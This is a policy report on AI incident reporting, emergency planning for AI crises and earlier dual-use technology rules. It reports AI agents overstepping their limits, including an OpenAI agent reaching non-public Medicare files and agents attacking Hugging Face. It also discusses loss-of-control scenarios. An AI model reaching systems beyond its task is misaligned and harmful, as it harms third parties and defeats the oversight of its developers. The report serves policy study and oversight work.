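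The White House met its deadline. Semafor reports that an official said the framework was complete by 1 August, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the briefing on 4 August. This is odd, because the order told officials to design the framework with developers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish it, so only participating companies would learn the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

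The tests themselves should stay secret, since publishing them could show attackers what to try and let developers tune a model to stay just below the threshold. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. A company that wasn't included in the first briefing can't easily decide whether to join a scheme it hasn't read. Outsiders also can't check how many models the government has tested or whom it warned afterwards.

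The order also led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws, but neither the clearinghouse nor the testing system requires companies to report incidents.

### 84 days to tell Australia

Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, has a public website for Medicare statistics. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, working on an internal research task about medical spending, reached files there that were not public. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account of what happened next, based on documents that the Australian government gave to parliament on 23 November.

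| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the site offline | 89 |
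| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |

The first date is the US date. It was already 19 June in Australia, so the wait would be 83 days by Australian dates.

The site went offline after 89 days, 84 of which had passed before OpenAI wrote to the government. For up to 55 of those 84 days, the company had not recorded the incident, a delay that better monitoring could have shortened. For at least 29 days, it had recorded the incident but told nobody in Australia, although an email would have been enough.

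The Australian government lost time too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for security tips that also receives hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. Nobody read the message for almost 36 hours, although the agency has a security centre that works around the clock. A weekend then passed before staff began checking the claim. They rated the impact "low", and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the message only after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had involved the institute.

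Five days from email to shutdown is still respectable, given that the message was unexpected and staff had to verify the flaw. Telling the rest of the government took longer, and that delay matters because the same agent might have reached other agencies' websites. OpenAI's agents had in fact breached several Australian government sites that June.

Officials were also slow to tell the public. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published six reports on misbehaving models, none of which covered this incident. Its reporting system puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", which gives the victim time to repair the flaw but can also hide an embarrassing delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September, about 14 weeks after it happened.

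OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notice of future breaches, closer monitoring during training and a review of agents' testing going back to November 2025. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

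### The victim that spoke first

OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing its records after a more visible incident, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. It made this public the next day.

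| Time from the start of the incident | Medicare | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Victim knows | 85 days | At most 5 days |
| Developer knows its agent was involved | At most 55 days | 9 days |
| Public knows of the incident | About 14 weeks | 5 days |
| Public knows of OpenAI's role | About 14 weeks | 10 days |

The Hugging Face figures are much better, mainly because the company noticed the intrusion and reported it. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing until it received the email. If Hugging Face had not reported the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken longer to search its old records, and Australia might have been told even later. Governments can't count on other victims to do the same, since a small hospital or town council would be less likely than a technology company to spot an intruder.

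A full account also took longer than the first announcement. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, but Congress was still asking for basic records two months after the attack. On 9 September, Republican senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

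### Using export law as an emergency brake

The US government had no law written for stopping the release of a dangerous model, so it used one written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a private letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

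Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government imposed the export controls after Amazon reported a way around these safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls entirely.

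Commerce probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately notify a company by letter that a product needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have often used such letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers. A ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented. It came ten days after Trump's order said that nothing in its testing section authorised compulsory licences for new models. The letter did not breach that provision, because it relied on a different law, but developers had reason to feel misled.

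Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risk and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Transformer, however, reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown but had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers. Both accounts may be partly right, since officials could have had a test result and still decided mostly on other grounds.

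The episode shows that the government can act within days once it learns of a problem. But the method has serious weaknesses. The letter was secret, and Commerce published no standard that Anthropic had failed or that another company could try to meet. The ban also took the model away from people using it for defence. An export licence does little to control an open-weight model that people abroad have already downloaded.

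Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether the bureau should get more money for enforcement before Congress had examined its policies. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

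Kessler suggested that the threat of another letter would encourage companies to use the voluntary testing system, and it probably will. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, and the company complied. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". But the threat of a sudden ban also gives a company a reason to keep quiet about a weakness in its own model and to report one in a competitor's.

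To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity involving its models, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That promise covered only Anthropic's models. On 18 June, while officials were still negotiating with Anthropic, a different developer's agent reached the Medicare files.

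### Promises first, protocols later

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to work to stop their tools from accessing other computers in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might have found the Medicare incident sooner by examining OpenAI's records, but would also have needed a duty or permission to tell Australia.

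On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Under its reported charter, it has 120 days to write a report for the president on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm of overregulation, so the report is due on 1 February 2027 at the earliest. The task force is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

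At its first meeting, in October, the task force agreed to develop ways for companies to send the government early warnings and regular notifications of such events. It did not discuss new laws or rules, NDTV reports. On 12 November one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, which suggests they were not yet finished. Democratic critics say a task force cannot replace enforceable safeguards. They have a point about companies that don't cooperate, but a common form, a contact point monitored day and night and an agreed deadline would have helped even in the Medicare case, where the company did eventually write.

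### Which reporting duties already bind

Some governments have made reporting compulsory. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), and the EU's AI Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The last column shows when each deadline would have fallen if it had applied to the Medicare incident, counting from 12 August because OpenAI had recorded the incident by then.

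| | Start | Time allowed after discovery | Medicare report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |
| California | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 27 August |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August |
| What OpenAI did | | At least 29 days | 10 September |

California's law was in force when the agent reached the Medicare site, and OpenAI is a Californian company, but the law probably did not require a report because it mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Any report would also have gone to California's emergency office rather than Services Australia. The EU's definition of a serious incident also focuses on grave harm to people, property, rights or critical infrastructure. Under these laws, companies might therefore not have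 to report the minor accidents that show what a more serious one could look like.

A wider definition would bring more reports, many of them trivial. This could make useful warnings harder to spot, as with the one that reached Services Australia's inbox among hoaxes. Governments could require a quick, short notice to the affected organisation in every case, and a full report to a regulator only in serious cases.

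Even New York's deadline would have cut only 26 of the 84 days, because it runs from when the company discovers the incident. To cut the rest, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents sooner. The EU comes closest, because its code of practice commits signatories to track serious incidents as well as report them. The code also sets firmer deadlines than the AI Act, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

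EU law also provides the power that Washington lacked in June. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test its model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California.

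Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Reporting duties in the United States could shrink before then. A bipartisan draft released in Congress in early June would set up a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. If a final version overrode the states' reporting rules without replacing them, American officials would again depend on what companies chose to tell them.

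## Do governments plan for AI crises that have not happened yet?

Once a government learns of a dangerous AI system, officials need to know who will act and what powers they have. Britain and the United States have plans for disasters that AI could help cause, such as a pandemic or a national power cut. They have published much less about crises in which the AI system itself is the problem, such as an agent escaping its developer's control. This is partly because governments usually rank threats to decide what to plan for, and nobody can say with much confidence how likely an AI crisis is.

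### How a risk register works

The British government ranks threats in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, covers 95 risks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, a department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after officials rule out highly unlikely extremes. The department then scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and expert panels review the result.

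One new entry in the UK's National Risk Register is a cyberattack on a water company. In this scenario, destructive software leaves the company unable to see or control its systems, and recovery could take several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that officials put the chance at 5 to 25% and the impact at "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has the same likelihood score, but its impact is rated catastrophic.

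Officials give the cyberattack and the pandemic the same 5 to 25% chance, but they assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. The yearly chance is therefore roughly 3 to 13% for the cyberattack and 1 to 6% for the pandemic.

Ranking risks helps ministers decide where to spend limited money, and it makes one department responsible for each risk. It works badly when nobody knows how likely a risk is. For example, a flood with a 10% chance of causing £1 billion of damage has an expected loss of £100 million. If an AI accident would cause £100 billion of damage, but experts' estimates of its chance range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, its expected loss is between £10 million and £10 billion, so it could rank well below the flood or far above it.

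### What the British register leaves out

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the British method excludes the risks that advanced AI creates. According to the paper, the method ignores emerging risks more than two years away, sets a minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year, and treats AI as a slow background trend instead of a possible emergency. Government documents support the last point better than the other two.

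The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack. An accident involving an AI agent would presumably have a five-year limit. Even two years is long enough for large changes in AI. If AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months holds, the length of hacking task that models can complete will grow about 34-fold in that period. Assessments will include such changes only if officials project the trend forward and don't just assess today's models.

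The likelihood floor comes from an older official guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. A risk generally needed at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening within a year. (The guide misprints this as 0.00001%, a hundred times too low.) But officials could also include an attack if they had credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. AI-assisted hacking would easily pass that test.

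A runaway AI system has no human attacker, so officials would have to estimate how likely the risk is. Some forecasters put the chance far above the minimum of 1 in 100,000, so that threshold alone might not exclude it. But the same guide let officials set a risk aside for later review if there was too little evidence to assess it. That looks like the bigger obstacle for AI, because evidence may arrive only with the first serious accident.

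The 2026 guide classes AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Departments must consider how chronic risks worsen acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. AI therefore appears in the register as something that makes a cyberattack faster or easier. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, did not commit to this but said the science department's separate AI risk register already included them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, a copy of the parliamentary record). The new entries described in the July guide do not include loss of control.

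The classification already looks dated. Britain published the register one day after OpenAI's agents ended their three-day attack on Hugging Face. The attack did far too little damage to count as a national emergency, but like an acute risk, it was sudden and had a beginning and an end.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Britain's experience with COVID-19 shows that a government can rank a threat correctly and still prepare badly. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials treated other new diseases as a much smaller problem. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) notes that the 2017 register projected "100 fatalities" from them. By January 2023, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people, according to a Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023).

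The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry reported on these preparations in July 2024. It said the government "virtually abandoned" its 2011 flu plan when the pandemic began (quoted in plawiuk, *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds*, 2024). NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service organisations, summarises five flaws in how officials assessed risk. They relied too heavily on a single flu scenario and planned more for coping with a disease's effects than for stopping its spread. They also neglected knock-on effects, long-term risks to vulnerable people, and the link between assessing a risk and planning for it.

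These flaws reinforced one another. Planners who expect flu to spread whatever the government does will prepare hospitals and mortuaries but have little reason to prepare mass testing. But people without symptoms could pass on COVID-19, so isolating the visibly ill was not enough, and officials needed tests and contact tracing on a scale nobody had planned for.

A government could make the same mistake with AI. It might rank AI-enabled cyberattacks as its top threat and prepare for one by a hostile state, then face an accident at a friendly company instead. Police and intelligence agencies would know how to respond to the hostile state, but it is less clear who would order the company to switch off its system.

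The inquiry recommended replacing single worst-case scenarios with a wider range, and the government is acting on this slowly. Pandemic planning now covers all five routes a disease can spread by. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) describes a review of the whole method for assessing risks, which will consider using several scenarios for each risk. Changes will start in 2027, about three years after the inquiry's report and seven years after the pandemic reached Britain.

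The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also recommended putting the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, in charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country, instead of leaving one department in charge. Ministers have only partly adopted this. The Cabinet Office now has an explicit leadership role in the most severe crises, but the energy department would still lead on a national power cut, as a minister explained in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Cabinet Office has also written plans for each catastrophic risk that indicate when it should take over, according to the UK Government. These plans are internal, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them covers an AI system that is out of control.

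### Listing what a state must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues start by asking how a government would have to respond to many different crises, then look for abilities that would help in most of them. This approach doesn't require knowing which crisis is most likely.

Emergency planners have worked this way before. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security published a list of capabilities it had derived from 15 disaster scenarios. Because 12 of the scenarios involved terrorism, the list also emphasised terrorism, and it remained influential long after the threats had changed.

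To avoid a similar bias, the researchers set three yes-or-no questions for each type of crisis and look for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, they ask whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few organisations have the AI system, and whether the system acts without human approval. These questions give eight scenarios. With the other three types of crisis (AI-enabled biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power), the total should be 32, but the paper gives 28 in one place and 29 in another.

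A capability is a function applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "deployment", for example, means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. The researchers list 65 capabilities and rate each one against a scenario in this order:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Effectiveness, from 1 to 3: would it change the outcome?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?
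- Externalities, from 1 to 3: how much harm would using it do to others?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?

A capability earns a point towards its "no-regret" count for each scenario in which it helps without doing severe harm:

no-regret count = number of scenarios where applicable = yes, effectiveness ≥ 2 and externalities ≤ 2

### One scenario rated by hand

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent that looks for flaws in hospital software. A set-up error lets the agent out of the test network, and it starts locking hospitals' booking systems. The company tells the government six hours later but hesitates to shut the model down because thousands of customers depend on it. Nobody intended the harm, only one company has the model, and the agent acts without approval.

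| Capability | Applicable | Effectiveness | Necessary | Externalities | Deployable | No-regret point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the company to shut the model down | Yes | 3 | Yes | 2 | No | 1 |
| Move patients to working hospitals | Yes | 2 | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Switch off every data centre in the country | Yes | 3 | No | 3 | No | 0 |
| Block suspicious DNA orders | No | | | | | 0 |

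The shutdown order gets a "no" for deployable because this imaginary country has no law that allows it. It still earns a point because the count includes any capability worth having, whether or not the government has it. A government should prepare such an order in advance because it is useful but impossible to improvise. Switching off every data centre would also stop the agent, but it would cut off hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the accident.

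In the second scenario, one answer changes. The model is now open-weight, and hundreds of hospital contractors are running their own copies. An order to the developer no longer stops the agent, so the order's effectiveness falls to 1 and it earns nothing. Moving patients still helps, so over the two scenarios it earns two points and the shutdown order earns one, even though the order was the only acceptable measure that could have ended the crisis by itself.

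A different planner might count only capabilities with an effectiveness of 3 and tolerable side effects. The shutdown order would then win by one point to none. The scores are also easy to dispute. If hospitals used the same model to read emergency scans, someone might raise the order's externalities score from 2 to 3, which would remove its only no-regret point.

### What the pilot found

In the researchers' pilot, mobilising public institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule they tried. But when they counted only decisive measures, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and cutting off a deployed AI system in 32%. If the overall ranking held in a larger study, governments could start by improving coordination without first agreeing on how likely each crisis is.

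The pilot also compared the capabilities each type of crisis needed with those a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. This makes sense because countries already have disease agencies, cyber agencies and laws for using them, whereas few officials are responsible for stopping a runaway AI system.

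The percentages deserve little weight. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, using its own members as raters. A few changed scores could move the results, and nobody has shown that the other 52 would follow the same pattern. The researchers say they aren't strongly confident in the results. They also assumed a "generic" competent government, so the better figures for cyber and biology don't show that any real agency is ready, and the cuts to CISA and American disease surveillance are reasons to doubt it.

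Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 worked nine times in ten, and their failures were unrelated, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time. So a government with most of these capabilities could still fail. This result also rests on a few people's ratings, but it suggests that rehearsing the whole response matters more than improving one part.

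Capability planning still requires judgement. Planners must choose how to weight scenarios, and if they count each one equally, adding five more cyber scenarios makes cyber capabilities look more useful. The method can also show that a legal power to shut down a model is worth having, but not whether a government should spend its next £10 million on that or on flood defences.

### Britain's test of its own capabilities

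The British government already ranks risks and also plans for the consequences that many of them share, such as hospitals without power. In 2026 it carried out a National Capabilities Assessment of 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team supported by the Government Office for Science challenged the findings.

Mengesha and colleagues consider this assessment the only way Britain can currently prepare for an AI emergency, because the register treats AI as a chronic risk. But the Cabinet Office measures the 23 capabilities against planning assumptions based on reasonable worst-case scenarios. If no scenario includes a runaway AI system, the assessment may not cover who could shut one down. The assessment is internal, and the government says only that it is acting on "systemic findings", so outsiders can't tell how the 23 capabilities scored or whether AI came up.

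Officials are also revising the "War Books", classified instructions for a national crisis last updated in 2004, according to Defence Online (2026).

### The American plan for a "black" cyberattack

In late November 2026 Newsweek reported that the United States had a plan for a "black" cyberattack, the most severe of six levels. Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek business publication that relayed the report, lists them:

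| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or trivial |
| 1 | Green | Wider effects not expected |
| 2 | Yellow | Wider effects possible |
| 3 | Orange | Measurable effect on security, safety or the economy expected |
| 4 | Red | Significant consequences expected |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to critical infrastructure, stable government or lives |

The government first published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016, and CISA released a draft update in December 2024. The draft covers every incident from level 2 upwards, not only level 5 ("black") attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. CISA would help victims protect and repair their systems, the Justice Department and the FBI would pursue the attackers, and the director of national intelligence would coordinate intelligence. Victims would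 manage their own recovery. A joint group would coordinate the federal effort, according to a Newsweek report quoted in Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5*.

This division of labour is valuable because agencies lose time when they argue over who leads. But CISA stressed that the plan is not a step-by-step manual. Officials would need more detailed plans for an attack that causes a blackout, when they might have to decide within hours which hospitals get generators first, or how to reach one another with the telephone network down.

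The update is also late. Public comments closed on 14 February 2025, and Newsweek was still describing a draft more than 21 months later. Meanwhile, AI models learned to take over whole company networks in tests. The roles in the draft probably still make sense because they don't depend on how an attack works. But the draft predates attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which came from an American company's own test. In such a case, the FBI would have nobody to arrest in the usual sense, and the quickest remedy might be to call the developer. President Trump's AI task force could propose who should make that call in its report, due in 2027.

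### Do exercises improve the real response?

An exercise can expose simple faults that are easy to miss in a written plan. If Australian officials had rehearsed receiving a warning from an AI company, they might have found that the warning could end up in an inbox that staff checked only once a day.

Governments have held few public exercises about AI. In June 2024 CISA brought officials and companies together to talk through an invented case, in what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. After a second exercise, it published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and agencies could share information about such incidents. The playbook is useful, but it doesn't show whether anyone responded faster afterwards. Both exercises also took place before AI models could break into a whole network.

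British pandemic planning gives the longest record, and it is discouraging. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* lists major exercises from 2003 to 2018, including one in 2016 on MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Yet before COVID-19 nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, so the exercises did little to prepare officials for them.

That record doesn't prove that exercises are useless. Britain might have done even worse without them, and there is no way to rerun the crisis to find out. The Cabinet Office has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, but that figure doesn't measure how well they would handle a crisis. Governments could get better evidence by repeating similar exercises and recording how long each decision took and whether officials had fixed the faults found the time before.

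The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, which would make such comparisons possible. Exercise Pegasus took place in autumn 2025, so the next would be due by autumn 2028. In 2027, Britain plans to hold Albiston Shadow, its largest home defence exercise in decades, to prepare for attacks by hostile states. Ministers and hundreds of officials are due to take part. The government says the exercise will cover "hybrid attacks", which could include AI-enabled hacking, but it has not announced a scenario in which an AI system acts on its own.

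## How quickly did governments adapt to earlier dual-use technologies?

Governments responded to earlier dual-use technologies at very different speeds. The United States passed a law on atomic energy a year after testing the first atomic bomb, but a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took almost 25 years. American biologists and officials settled the first safety rules for gene splicing in three years. Officials have rewritten the rules for research on enhanced viruses several times since 2011, and the latest version is still not fully in place. After the first major internet worm, the US government announced a response centre within five weeks, but it did not set a general patching deadline for civilian agencies for another 26 years.

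### Nuclear technology: a quick law and a slow treaty

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split. Fission releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei, so physicists soon saw that a bomb might be possible. In October 1939 President Roosevelt received a warning signed by Albert Einstein, and an advisory committee on uranium met that month.

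The committee's job was to find out whether America could use fission, and nobody in government was yet trying to limit it. Public debate about control began only after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The Army supported a first bill, May-Johnson. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress and eventually President Truman rejected it because it gave the military too much power, an objection that scientists pressed hard. A rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon put civilians in charge. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the Senate passed it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and that Truman signed it on 1 August.

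National control of nuclear technology came quickly because the government already owned almost everything it wanted to control. The Army's wartime project had built the plants that made the bomb's materials, so Congress mainly had to decide which part of government would run them. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, in what the Nuclear Museum describes as an enormous transfer of installations and staff. The law creating the commission also banned private ownership of the key materials and kept most nuclear information secret, even from Britain, which had helped build the bomb and went on to test its own in 1952.

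Congress knew it was legislating early. In the law's opening declaration, reprinted in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1965), Congress found that scientists could now release atomic energy on a large scale, but that nobody could yet tell how civilian use would change society, so the law would have to be revised from time to time. Congress revised it in 1954 to let private companies build reactors.

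International control of nuclear technology required agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear work and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* recounts that the United States set up its own commission as the United Nations commission failed to deal with the problem. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

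The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, but at first it could inspect only what countries chose to submit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, while the five that had already tested them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Fear that the weapons would spread had helped persuade the superpowers to cooperate. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today.

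Inspection works because a bomb needs a scarce material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants. Inspectors can keep accounts of it, as a bank does with cash:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 102 kg, then 8 kg is missing, about the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Inspectors cannot use this accounting method to find a plant that a country has hidden, as Iraq hid some of its plants before 1991. The method would also not detect the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place.

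### Recombinant DNA: scientists write the first rules

In 1973 a team led by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in California joined DNA from different sources and put it into bacteria, which copied it. This technique is called recombinant DNA. Boyer described the work at a conference that June, and listeners worried that someone might create a dangerous microbe by accident.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and NIH did so in October.

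About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait. NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

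The scientists could settle this among themselves because the question was largely technical and relatively few laboratories had the skills. Most of those laboratories also depended on public money, so NIH could enforce what the scientists decided. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, though both were urgent. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but in the years around Asilomar it was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

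The guidelines also left out private companies. Boyer had co-founded one, Genentech, two months before NIH published the guidelines. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to cover everyone and passed none, so most companies promised to follow the guidelines. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University, passed its own binding rules in 1977. British regulations of 1978 required every laboratory, public or private, to notify the authorities before it started such work.

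NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1979, after tests suggested that the weakened bacteria posed little danger and years of work had produced no known outbreak. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Admirers see this as a model of good regulation because the rules started strict and were relaxed as evidence came in. Critics think the scientists frightened the public over nothing, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. Both views rely partly on hindsight. The evidence that allowed NIH to relax the rules did not exist in 1974, and a pause of several months was a small delay to accept in order to get it.

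The gap for private companies remains. NIH (2026) describes the current guidelines as a condition of its awards, so they apply to the institutions it supports. In August 2026, it proposed replacing them with a broader policy that would also cover work on natural pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents this as a way to keep oversight in step with changing risks while removing paperwork for low-risk research. The new policy would still be a condition of NIH funding, so it would not cover companies that take no NIH money.

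### Enhanced pathogens: fifteen years of restarts

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for. Opponents feared the virus might escape or someone might copy the work.

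In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of two papers. The board reversed its position in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full. The researchers paused their own work for a year. US government policies then changed repeatedly.

| Date | Step in the United States | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Policies tell agencies, then institutions, to review risky research | Both stay in use until replaced |
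| 17 October 2014 | Pause on new funding for some work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | Lasts three years and two months |
| December 2017 | The health department (HHS) adopts a review framework | No other agency develops one |
| May 2024 | A single policy is to replace the earlier ones from 6 May 2025 | The White House orders a replacement on 5 May 2025 |
| 20 July 2026 | A new policy bans federal money for the most dangerous work | Last steps due 16 January 2027 |

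The 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding was only partial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), officials sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, but it is unclear which of 36 initial projects stopped. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said his agency had continued to assess and fund some experiments, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on the day HHS's framework replaced it.

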